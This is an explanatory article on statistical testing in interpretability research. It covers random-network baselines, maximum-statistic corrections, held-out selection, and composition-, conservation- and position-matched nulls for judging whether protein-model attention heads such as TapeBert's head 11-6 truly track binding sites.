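The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the trained network among the candidates. If it were another random network, every ordering of the *B* + 1 scores would be equally likely, so it would rank first with probability 1/(*B* + 1) and in the top *k* with probability *k*/(*B* + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula and notes that it controls false positives for any number of random networks, although the p-value can't go below 1/(*B* + 1).

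The observed proportion, *b*/*B*, understates the p-value. With 20 random networks, *b*/*B* is at most 0.05 when *b* is 0 or 1, which happens by chance with probability 2/21, or 9.5%.

The error gets much worse with many tests, as *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows for gene studies. With 1,000 permutations and 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will have *b* = 0 even if no gene has a real effect. Their p-values of zero remain significant after any correction, since zero is below every threshold. If someone compared each of TapeBert's 144 heads separately with 100 random scores, one or two would get a p-value of zero by chance.

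Clustered arcs don't invalidate the Monte Carlo test, because each network contributes only one score. The random networks' attention should still be as concentrated as the trained network's, since more concentrated attention makes extreme scores more likely.

### One score per network: the maximum statistic

The best trained head is compared with the best head of each random network, whose score is called the maximum statistic. This accounts for the search over heads, because the best head is chosen from 144 in every network, trained or random.

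It controls the family-wise error rate because at least one null head exceeds a threshold *u* exactly when the highest null head does:

$$P(\text{at least one } T_h > u) = P(\max_h T_h > u)$$

*Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* gives this derivation for brain scans, where a researcher may test 100,000 locations at once. The method needs no assumption about how the tests depend on one another. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, for another kind of brain scan, that permuting whole images preserves the dependence between tests. Scoring whole random networks likewise preserves the dependence between heads.

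Comparing only the best heads takes much less computation than testing each head separately. If TapeBert's best head scores higher than the best heads of 19 random networks, then p = 1/20 = 0.05. With a Bonferroni correction across TapeBert's 144 heads, a single head is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/144, or 1/2,880, so it must exceed 2,879 random scores. That number rises to 9,599 for a model with 480 heads and 15,359 for ProtAlbert.

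Pooling all the heads of 20 random networks gives 2,880 scores, but heads in the same network share embeddings and earlier layers. The pooled scores therefore form 20 clusters, and scores within a cluster are still dependent.

The same maxima also give a corrected p-value for every other head. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes this method for brain images. Suppose we take the highest score from each of 99 random networks, and the five largest are 11.8%, 11.2%, 10.9%, 10.6% and 10.4%.

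| Trained head's share | Random maxima at least as high | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 48.2% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 11.0% | 2 | 0.03 |
| 10.5% | 4 | 0.05 |
| 10.0% | 5 or more | 0.06 or more |

These p-values need no further correction for the number of heads, but they rest on the assumption that trained heads without a real preference for sites would score like random heads. A head that has learned to attend to cysteine violates this assumption.

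Nineteen random networks are only the minimum, because the p-value rises to 0.10 if even one of them has a higher maximum than the trained network. With 99, up to four can have a higher maximum before the p-value passes 0.05. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* cites advice to use about 1,000 permutations when searching scans for regions where radiation causes harm. Running that many random networks would be slow, but a researcher can also apply the maximum statistic to permuted labels, which requires computing the trained model's attention only once.

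Heads with few arcs can distort the maximum. A head with 100 arcs varies by about 2.1 points from chance alone, ten times as much as one with 10,000, so the highest random score tends to come from the noisiest heads. A well-measured head at 9% might then not count as significant because of noise in other heads. To reduce this problem when using permuted labels, the researcher can subtract each head's average permuted score and divide by the standard deviation of those scores before taking the maximum.

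The same approach can cover a larger family of tests. If a study tries three thresholds and 26 properties, the researcher repeats the whole search on each random network or permutation and records the highest standardised score. Adding closely related tests then makes the significance cutoff only slightly stricter, whereas Bonferroni counts each one as a full extra test.

### Why the top head's score is too high

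A significant maximum shows that the best head beats chance, but that head's measured share still tends to overestimate its true share. Each measured share includes sampling error, and the highest of 144 probably has a positive error. If every head truly sends 13% of its arcs to sites, with a standard error of 2 points, the highest measured share will be about 18%, and the same head will fall back to about 13% on new proteins.

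For 144 heads with independent errors of similar size, the average bias is at most about 2.6 standard errors, and it reaches that level only if all heads have the same true share. If head 11-6 had 198 effective observations, its standard error would be 3.6 points and its bias at most about 9 points. Its true share would still be around 39%, eight times the background. The bias is more serious for heads that barely lead the others.

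Choosing heads and testing them on the same data is called circular analysis or "double dipping", and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists it. Intervals calculated after the selection don't remove the bias. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence, kept the selected heads fixed in every bootstrap sample and states that its uncertainty estimates are conditional on that selection.

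Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the head on one set of proteins and measuring it on another, as Thorstenson did for contacts. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the second measurement is unbiased for the chosen head. It also needs no correction for the other heads, because the researchers test only one head on the second set.

If the first half of the data identifies the right head, testing that head on the second half gives both an unbiased estimate and a more sensitive test than a Bonferroni correction on the full dataset. Halving the proteins raises the standard error by a factor of √2, so the head must exceed the background by 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.8 of the original standard errors. The Bonferroni correction requires 3.58 standard errors for TapeBert and 3.99 for ProtAlbert.

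In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) used such a split to study which of GPT-2's 144 heads matter for copying a word from earlier in the text. Huang switched off each head in turn and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. The five heads with the largest drops on 100 examples averaged a drop of 0.412 on 100 new examples. Random sets of five heads averaged 0.029, and none of the 1,000 sets had a drop as large as that of the chosen five, so p = 1/1,001.

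The random sets came from the same trained model, so this result shows that some heads reliably matter more than others, but it doesn't compare them with an untrained network. Huang also tested whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger run with 500 examples. The heads were still important for copying in the larger run, but the evidence that they specialise in it was weaker.

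The sets used to select and test heads must also be unrelated. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used different names and sentence templates in each set, because shared ones could carry a chance preference from one to the other. For proteins, the researcher should put each family entirely in one set. Otherwise, the test set could contain a near-copy of a protein used to select a head, and the same chance hits could recur.

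A held-out result can still be specific to one kind of data. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, tested whether attention in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, predicts which genes respond when an experiment silences another gene. Layer 13, which Kendiukhov chose using separate brain data, did no better than a simple correlation between genes. A search over all 18 layers, using different data for selection and testing, favoured layer 15. Its small advantage was significant after correction (p = 0.017) but reversed in experiments that activated genes instead of silencing them.

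## What happens to other interpretability findings when a random network is the baseline?

Some findings disappear, some shrink and some hardly change. The outcome depends largely on whether the property can be predicted from single words or amino acids, because random layers preserve their identity. A classifier can tell positive from negative film reviews using any layer of BERT, but it does not do so measurably better than with random copies of the network. In a protein model, features that match database labels such as binding sites vanished when researchers scrambled the weights, but features for single amino acids remained.

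### The dead salmon and its successors

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many locations in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and picked out some whose signal seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any complete analysis that produces an explanation for a system with no relevant mechanism.

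The paper's first demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights. Some summary measures of the network's internal vectors correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. As the paper acknowledges, these correlations would probably not be significant after a correction for multiple tests. Such a correction doesn't rule out an effect that is far above chance but no larger than a random network produces.

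Researchers encountered this problem earlier with image models. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that led a network to its decision. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 test in which many saliency methods gave nearly the same map after researchers replaced all the network's parameters with random ones. In many cases the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained network. People find edges important in a picture, so the maps looked convincing whether or not the network had learned anything.

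### Probes against 100 random networks

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares three kinds of probe with guessing and then with 100 random networks.

| Property | Network | What the random versions keep | Against guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | Architecture | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
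| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Architecture | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | Architecture and trained embeddings | Better from the embeddings on | The final layers are better |

The sentiment probes used 1,000 sentences and averaged the vectors of all the words in each. A probe on a random BERT probably does well because the network gives each word a fairly consistent vector. The probe can then learn that sentences containing the vector for "terrible" tend to be negative, which amounts to counting words. A probe on the trained network can use the same shortcut.

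BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. With 1,000 sentences, chance alone moves accuracy by one or two percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small advantage.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar warning about parts of speech. BERT's outer layers contain this information, but much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. Comparing the trained network's score with chance therefore attributes to the network information that the input supplied. The difference between the trained and random networks' scores is a better measure of what training added.

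The part-of-speech result also depends on how strictly one corrects for the number of layers. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require a p-value of 0.0042, which is too low to obtain with 100 random networks, so no layer could pass. Applying the maximum statistic to layers instead of heads would avoid this problem.

The third experiment tests whether Pythia encodes a map of the world, as earlier work on language models had suggested. The embeddings of place names alone gave an *R*², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe accounts for, of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Adding random layers lowered *R*² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network scored higher than this baseline, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers.

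Those embeddings were also learned during training. If the trained layers had only matched the random ones, the layers would have added nothing to what the embeddings contain, but Pythia would still have learned some geography.

Each experiment uses one trained network, so the 100 random networks don't measure how much results vary between training runs. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies of neural circuits examine a single model, and that researchers typically don't know whether their findings would hold for another random seed.

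### Sparse autoencoders on random text models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each internal vector of a larger model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to reconstruct the vector. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept.

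Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. To score a feature, they had a separate language model read passages that activate it and write a description. The language model then used the description to judge whether marked words in passages activated the feature.

The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, while a control with random inputs stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of a one-layer text model in which the scores clearly separated trained from random weights.

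The scores don't capture a difference in what the features of trained and random networks respond to. A feature that responds to one word fragment is easy to describe and test, and random networks produce many of these. Heap and colleagues measured the difference with entropy, which is 0 bits if all of a feature's activity falls on one fragment and 3 bits if it spreads evenly over eight. Entropy tended to be lower in the random models.

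Simple algebra shows why random layers can leave such features intact. Suppose an input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are feature directions and only a few entries of *z* are nonzero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of *z* are active, so an autoencoder may be able to recover them from the output. Heap and colleagues found signs in toy models that random networks can also make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect explains the results on Pythia.

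Models with random weights do much worse on a different measure. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of a model's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the study's threshold of 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. In an untrained Mistral 7B, 11 did. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones.

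The study used only one random seed, so it can't show how much the untrained scores vary between seeds. According to the study, these scores exceed 0.5 because similarities between word embeddings pass through the random layers. The same information from the input thus produces a near-tie under one score and a clear gap under another.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise part of the autoencoder, which tests the autoencoder instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this mainly on Gemma-2-2B, freezing either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a less strict version, decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

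The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on finding single features that identify a concept, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts by changing features.

The closest matches come mostly from the softer version, which is far from random because it can learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

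With a partly frozen decoder, one type of autoencoder explained 79% of the variance in the model's vectors, compared with 85% after full training. Freezing the decoder completely reduced the share explained to 58% and lowered the editing score from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

However, finding a feature for a given concept was almost as easy with a completely frozen decoder. In one comparison, the frozen and fully trained versions both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

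*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts protein structures and answers questions about function, found a wider gap with a similar baseline. With a trained autoencoder, 13.7% of the features matched a label from the protein database Swiss-Prot, compared with 1.1% with an untrained one. Most of the labelled features detect a family or domain, so the gap is weak evidence about binding sites. The protein model had trained weights in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how many features would match a label if the protein model were random.

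### A protein model with scrambled weights

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, randomised the protein model itself by shuffling the values within each weight matrix and bias of a small, six-layer version of ESM-2. This preserves the values in each matrix, and so their mean and variance, but destroys their learned arrangement. They then trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, including binding sites and structural motifs.

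A feature counted as a match if its F1 score exceeded 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's active residues that carry the label, with recall, here the share of labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Each match had to pass on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on another.

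| Source | Features or neurons that match a concept |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder on the trained model | Up to 2,548 per layer |
| Single neurons of the trained model | Up to 46 per layer |
| Autoencoder on the scrambled model | 0 |

The scrambled model still had hundreds of features strongly associated with single amino acids. Simon and Zou tried 20 autoencoders per layer on the trained model and only six on the scrambled one. The extra attempts gave the trained model some advantage, but hardly enough to explain the size of the gap between the two models.

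Trained and random networks may be easier to tell apart on proteins than on text because proteins use so few symbols. A feature for a single word can look like a meaningful concept, but the equivalent protein feature only identifies one of about 20 amino acids, and most database labels depend on context as well as on the amino acid. Heap and colleagues cite a similar result in chess, where autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They note that a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the way that a rare word is.

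### What a match with a random network means

Some researchers thought the tie on Pythia revealed a flaw in the scoring and was weak evidence about sparse autoencoders. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-word features are the easiest kind to score. Another expected features from random networks to look much worse on inspection. The thread also quotes the 2023 study of a one-layer model, in which Anthropic researchers could make little sense of the random model's features beyond those for single words.

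Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders capture what training adds, not that autoencoders fail to capture it. This conclusion is narrower than the dead salmon comparison suggests, but it still undermines any paper whose main evidence is the average score.

A finding that also appears in a random network is not necessarily wrong, because a random network still turns words into vectors, mixes them, and preserves some of the structure of its input. If an autoencoder finds a feature for the word "file" in a random network, that feature may describe the network correctly, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to training.

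*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with these shows whether training improves predictions beyond what the architecture, tokenization and fitted predictor already provide.

A finding can also fail to beat a baseline because the baseline is close to the maximum score. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) compared the similarity of certain directions in language models with that of random directions that had the same covariance as the model's internal vectors. In Qwen, a few dimensions dominate, so almost all the random directions point the same way. The 95th percentile of their similarity was 0.995 out of 1, which left even a real effect almost no room to exceed it. In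 another model, OLMo-3, the 95th percentile was 0.26.

Attention could produce the same problem on a small set of proteins. If each head of a norm-matched random model sends nearly all its arcs to a few residues, the best of 144 heads may hit mostly binding sites by chance. A trained head could then fail the test even if it does attend disproportionately to binding sites.

### What beating a random network leaves open

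*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of such artefacts "a low bar". It argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. The deeper problem, it argues, is that incompatible explanations often fit the same network equally well.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that copies an input bit to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. With either unit switched off, the output is still correct, so A alone and B alone each seem to explain the behaviour. A random baseline can't distinguish these explanations because both fit perfectly, but an intervention can. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation based on B alone fails to predict.

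A network trained on a different problem can be a harder baseline than an untrained one. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares each network that solves a physics equation with five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations. A result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these baselines. The study rejects shuffling as a baseline because its concepts vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, so every concept exceeds the shuffled baseline by more than five standard deviations.

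An interpretation can remain in doubt even when a test rejects every null. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia and linked each feature to the word fragment most over-represented among its activations. A feature passed if the fragment was more than four times as common among those activations as in the text overall. This ratio resembles the tenfold enrichment of TapeBert's best head for binding sites.

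All 16 artificial null features failed the test. The study then took the 150 most enriched features in each of four model layers and removed them one at a time. Removal harmed predictions of the linked fragment more than other predictions for 45% of the features the study could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of matched control features. Enrichment was therefore informative, but removal gave no further support for more than half of the strongly enriched features evaluated.

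*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not require a test for exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. A biologist who ranks 144 heads to decide which to study next needs no random network, but does need one to report that head 11-6 has learned to find binding sites.

### How far the results carry over to attention heads

Residue identity can influence attention in a random protein model too, but papers still cite the headline percentages without comparing them to a random network. For example, the review *From conservation scores to language models* compares the figures of up to 51% for binding sites and 64% for modifications only with their background frequencies.

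The near-ties between trained and random networks are less likely to carry over to the attention-focus statistic. A probe on BERT has 768 adjustable weights per class and is trained on labelled examples, so it can extract almost any information that the vectors contain in a simple form. The attention-focus statistic has no adjustable weights, so a researcher can only choose among the heads, and a random head should favour binding sites only through their residue type or position. In the studies of grammar, single random heads scored close to chance on most relations.

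Probes are also much less sensitive than the attention-focus statistic to the scale of the random weights. If two words differ only slightly in a random network's vectors, a linear probe can multiply the difference by a large weight. The attention-focus statistic doesn't rescale differences this way, so norm-matched weights matter more for attention than one would expect from the probe experiments.

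A search over attention heads also covers fewer candidates than a search over autoencoder features. If the scores were independent, the best of the 73,728 features in one of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders would typically be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean by chance, compared with 2.6 for the best of 144 heads. Chance matches are therefore a greater danger with autoencoders, although the difference shrinks when an attention study searches many heads, properties and thresholds.

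The scrambled model in Simon and Zou's protein experiment had no matching features by the F1 test, but it could still contain heads that look enriched for binding sites. If 15% of histidines are binding residues, as in the earlier example, a feature active on every histidine has a precision of 15%. Even with perfect recall, its F1 is only 2 × 0.15 / 1.15, or 0.26, which is too low to count as a match. A head that attends only to histidines would still score well above the background frequency.

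## Does a significant head follow the sites, or something that goes with them?

A head can pass every test described so far by following something that often occurs with binding sites, such as cysteine, evolutionary conservation or a particular position in the chain. Judging by published annotation rates, a preference for cysteine could account for most of the attention that TapeBert's head 11-6 pays to modified residues, but only about a quarter of its attention to binding sites. The rest may reflect the sites themselves or the kinds of protein in which the head's arcs occur.

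### One head with three labels

Head 11-6 sends 83.2% of its arcs to cysteine, 64% to modified residues and 48.2% to binding sites. Vig and colleagues measured the cysteine share on ProteinNet, a dataset of proteins with known structures, and the other two on a separate set with labels from the PDB. The cysteine share could differ in the second set, but if it is similar, only about 16.8% of the arcs go to other amino acids. Even if all of those go to labelled residues, at least 47.2% of the head's arcs would go to modified cysteines and at least 31.4% to cysteines at binding sites.

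Cysteine therefore dominates all three results, and the usual baselines can't show whether head 11-6 attends to the sites or just to cysteines. A head that attended only to cysteines would exceed the background frequency for any label that cysteines carry more often than average. It would also beat shuffled attention and probably a random-weight model.

### The composition-matched null

A composition-matched null keeps the share of attention that each amino-acid type receives and randomises only which residues of that type carry the label. Let *r<sub>t</sub>* be the share of a head's arcs that land on type *t*, and *q<sub>t</sub>* the probability that a residue of type *t* is annotated. The expected score is

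$$p_{\text{comp}} = \sum_t r_t \, q_t$$

A hypothetical head sends 80% of its arcs to cysteine and 10% to histidine, and it scores 48% on binding sites in each of two hypothetical datasets. The datasets differ only in how often each amino acid is part of a site.

| Residue type | Share of the head's arcs | Chance of being a site, dataset A | Chance of being a site, dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cysteine | 80% | 55% | 10% |
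| Histidine | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| All others | 10% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| **Expected score** | | **47.3%** | **9.7%** |

If cysteine makes up 1.3% of residues and histidine 2.7%, both datasets have a background frequency of 4.8%, and the head would look ten times enriched in each. In dataset A, the head's preference for cysteine and histidine explains almost all of the 48%. In dataset B, the head scores about five times what its preferences predict, so it must favour the particular cysteines and histidines that belong to sites, or the proteins that contain them.

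### How often cysteine and histidine carry a label

Teso and Passerini (2014), in *Joint probabilistic-logical refinement of multiple protein feature predictors*, examined 5,275 cysteines in animal proteins from the PDB. Of these, 46.6% formed disulfide bonds and 8.7% bound a metal. Only two did both, so about 55% did one or the other.

Vig and colleagues don't list the modifications in their labels, but the labels almost certainly included cysteines in disulfide bridges, cysteines bound to metals, or both. Gao and colleagues report that the PDB's American website counted both groups as modified. The archive's current scheme, described in wwPDB's *Protein Modifications Remediation (PTM & PCM)*, also includes disulfide bridges. Cysteines with other modifications make up only about 1.5% of the 11.4 million annotated cysteines in *CysDBase*. Without disulfides or bound metals, there would hardly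 be enough modified cysteines to receive 47% of the head's arcs.

If 55% of cysteines are modified, as in animal proteins, a head that sends 83.2% of its arcs to randomly chosen cysteines would send about 46% of its arcs (0.832 × 0.55) to modification sites. The observed 64% is 1.4 times that, far below the 80-fold enrichment over the background.

Overall composition probably doesn't explain the full 64%, however. Modified residues make up 0.8% of positions and cysteines 1.3%, so even if every modified residue were a cysteine, only 62% of cysteines would be modified, and the expected score would be 51%. If these frequencies hold in the labelled dataset, the other 13 percentage points must come from the head attending more to certain proteins or to certain cysteines within them.

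For binding sites, the expected score is much lower. Khazanov and Carlson (2013), in *Exploring the Composition of Protein-Ligand Binding Sites on a Large Scale*, analysed 3,295 proteins, mostly enzymes, and counted the residues within 4 ångströms of biologically relevant ligands such as substrates and drugs. Cysteine made up 1.7% of those residues and histidine 4.5%. Bayes' rule converts these shares into the probability that a given cysteine is at a site, here with the frequencies from Vig and colleagues' data:

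$$P(\text{site} \mid \text{Cys}) = \frac{P(\text{Cys} \mid \text{site}) \, P(\text{site})}{P(\text{Cys})} = \frac{0.017 \times 0.048}{0.013} \approx 6.3\%$$

The same calculation gives 8.0% for histidine. Including sites that bind metal ions would raise both rates. *Integrated analysis of the redoxome and zinc proteome links ribosomal protein oxidation* reports that about 40% of the zinc-binding residues in PDB structures are cysteines and 30% are histidines. Adding the full 8.7% of cysteines that bind a metal raises the estimate for cysteine to 15%. A head with 11-6's preference for cysteine would then score about 13% on binding sites, so the observed 48.2% is 3.6 times the expected score.

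The expected 13% is a rough estimate, because the rates come from different collections of proteins and depend on what counts as a site. Labels based only on distance also include residues near chemicals left over from crystallisation. Khazanov and Carlson found that histidine made up 6.0% of the residues around such molecules, a higher share than around functional ligands, so these labels would inflate a histidine head's score.

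### Composition within each protein

Average rates for a whole dataset can mislead when a head's arcs are concentrated in unusual proteins. This appears to be true of head 11-6, because 9.3% of its arcs still go to cysteine after shuffling, seven times the background rate.

Disulfide bonds, for example, depend partly on a protein's location. Teso and Passerini explain that chemical conditions hinder these bonds in the cytosol, the fluid inside a cell, but not outside the cell. When they gave their prediction method each protein's true location, where known, its accuracy at identifying bonded cysteines rose from 80.4% to 85.7%.

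Suppose a secreted protein has ten cysteines, all in disulfide bonds, and a cytosolic protein has ten cysteines, none bonded. A head has 90 arcs to cysteines in the secreted protein and 10 to cysteines in the cytosolic one. Half the cysteines are bonded, so the null with pooled rates predicts a score of 50%. The head scores 90%, although neither protein contains both bonded and free cysteines to distinguish.

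A stricter version therefore uses each protein's own rates. Let *n<sub>x,t</sub>* be the number of arcs to residues of type *t* in protein *x*, *L<sub>x,t</sub>* the number of those residues and *K<sub>x,t</sub>* the number that are annotated:

$$p_{\text{comp}} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_t n_{x,t} \, K_{x,t} / L_{x,t}}{\sum_x \sum_t n_{x,t}}$$

For the two proteins, this gives (90 × 1 + 10 × 0)/100, or 90%, which matches the head's score.

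The pooled version tests whether a head finds modified residues across a dataset, while the stricter version tests whether it distinguishes them from other cysteines in the same protein. A protein whose cysteines are all labelled can't provide evidence for the stricter claim, because any arc to a cysteine is a hit. Researchers should therefore report how many arcs fall in proteins with both labelled and unlabelled cysteines.

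To get a p-value as well as an expected score, the researcher can repeatedly permute the labels among residues of the same type within each protein and record the highest score over all 144 heads each time. The test needs no new training. Vig and colleagues' code computes the attention statistics for TapeBert in several hours, and it is still public, although Salesforce archived it in 2025.

A head that fails this test could still be related to binding. Most zinc-binding residues are cysteines or histidines, so a network that had learned about zinc sites might well use a head that attends to cysteine. The percentage for binding sites would then be accurate, but it would add nothing to the finding that the head attends preferentially to cysteine.

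### Evolutionary conservation

A head may also attend to conserved residues in general, whether or not they bind anything. Teso and Passerini note that incorrect disulfide bonds can cause misfolding, so a cysteine in a disulfide bond may be highly conserved even if it touches no ligand.

Suppose 10% of residues are highly conserved and 30% of those are binding sites, compared with 2.2% of all other residues. The background frequency is then 5%. A head that sends 95% of its arcs to randomly chosen conserved residues scores

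$$0.95 \times 30\% + 0.05 \times 2.2\% \approx 28.6\%$$

That is almost six times the background, even though the head makes no distinction between conserved binding residues and other conserved residues.

A conservation-matched null compares sites with equally conserved residues that are not sites. The researcher first aligns each protein with its relatives, so that corresponding residues form columns. The entropy of a column measures its variability:

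$$H = -\sum_t f_t \log_2 f_t$$

Here *f<sub>t</sub>* is the fraction of sequences with amino acid *t* in that column. *H* is 0 bits if every sequence has a histidine there, and 1 bit if half have histidine and half have glutamine. The researcher then permutes the labels only among residues with similar entropy, or pairs each site with a non-site of similar entropy and compares how much attention the two receive.

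Ideally, each pair would also share an amino-acid type and come from the same protein. This is often impossible, because a protein of 250 residues has only about three cysteines on average. The researcher can then look for matches in other proteins, or fit a regression that uses each residue's protein, type, entropy and whether it is a site to predict the attention it receives. The regression uses more data than matching, but it relies on assumptions about how these factors combine.

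If head 11-6 gave binding sites no more attention than equally conserved non-sites, Vig and colleagues' evolutionary explanation could still be right. The head would be following conservation, so "binding sites" would be too specific a name for what it attends to.

### Sites that cluster along the chain

Permuting labels one at a time ignores any clustering of the real sites, and a single ligand can create several labels at once. According to *Integrated analysis of the redoxome and zinc proteome links ribosomal protein oxidation*, more than 67% of sites for a single zinc ion have four binding partners. Often all four are residues of the protein, and their labels aren't independent evidence because they bind the same ion.

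A circular shift moves all the labels in a protein together, and those that pass the end of the chain reappear at the start:

$$a'_j = a_{(j-k) \bmod L}$$

In this formula, positions run from 0 to *L* − 1, *a<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if position *j* is a site, and *k* is the random distance. The gaps between labels change only where a cluster crosses the end of the chain.

Suppose a protein of 100 residues has a block of ten neighbouring sites, and a head attends to a block of ten neighbouring residues, five of which are sites. Both methods give an average overlap of one residue, but different probabilities for an overlap of five.

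| How the labels move | Standard deviation of the overlap | Chance of an overlap of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each label separately | 0.9 | About 1 in 1,500 |
| All labels by the same distance | 2.4 | 11 in 100 |

The circular shift is the fairer test if the head attends to blocks of neighbouring residues for reasons unrelated to binding. Researchers use the same method on genomic labels.

The circular-shift null usually moves a label onto a different amino acid, so a head that simply attends to cysteines would beat it easily, just as it beats shuffled attention. The composition-matched null keeps residue types but breaks up clusters, so a head that only follows clusters could beat it. A head should beat both nulls, although even then composition and clustering together might produce the score. Using only shifts that put the labels on a similar mix of amino acids would control for both,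 but a short protein may have few such shifts or none.

Shifting the sites along the chain also doesn't preserve their arrangement in space. Two binding residues 100 positions apart can touch the same ligand, but the residues 20 positions along from each could be far apart in the folded protein.

### Positions that attract attention whatever they contain

Some heads attend by position. Vig and colleagues' conference slides show that TapeBert's head 6-1 attends to the previous residue and head 6-8 to the residue five places ahead. Such heads do little to distort the attention-focus statistic. If every residue sends an arc to the one before it, almost every residue receives exactly one arc, so the score is close to the fraction of residues that are sites.

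A head that always attends to the same position is more likely to be mistaken for one that follows a site if many proteins have the site there. Most proteins begin with methionine, so a head that always attended to the first residue would seem to follow methionine. TapeBert's head 3-10 sends 73.5% of its arcs to methionine, but that percentage alone doesn't show how many of them go to the first residue.

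The simplest control is to swap complete sets of labels between unrelated proteins of similar length. This preserves the sites' clustering and their typical positions along the chain, but breaks their connection to the residues of the particular protein. A head that scores just as high with another protein's labels is following position. The researcher can also drop the first and last few residues and recalculate the score.

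Hart, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, measured the role of position directly. They approximated each attention score, before softmax, as a sum of three parts:

$$s_{ij} \approx a(i-j) + b(k_j) + c(q_i)$$

The first part depends only on the distance between the two positions, the second on the key of the residue that receives attention, and the third on the query of the residue that sends it. Softmax cancels the third part. Hart and colleagues fitted the parts by linear regression and divided the variance of the first by the variance of the second. A high ratio means that attention depends more on distance than on content.

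They did this for 1,000 proteins and four protein models, three of which Vig and colleagues had also studied. In every model except ProtXLNet, the ratio varied more between proteins, heads and layers than in the corresponding text model. A head that follows content in one protein may therefore follow distance more closely in another, so a picture of one protein is weak evidence of what a head generally does.

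This method can't identify every positional head. If a head always attends to the first residue, the distance to that residue differs for every source position, so the regression would assign much of the preference to the second part, which is supposed to measure content. A preference for cysteine would also appear in the second part, so the ratio could show that head 11-6 depends little on distance, but not whether it follows cysteines or binding sites.

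### Disabling the head

All these controls still measure only an association between attention and labels. To test whether the model uses a head, a researcher can disable it and see how the predictions change. Let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the probability that the model gives to the correct residue at a hidden position *j*, and let *p′<sub>j</sub>* be the same probability with the head disabled. The loss at that position is

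$$\Delta_j = \log p_j - \log p'_j$$

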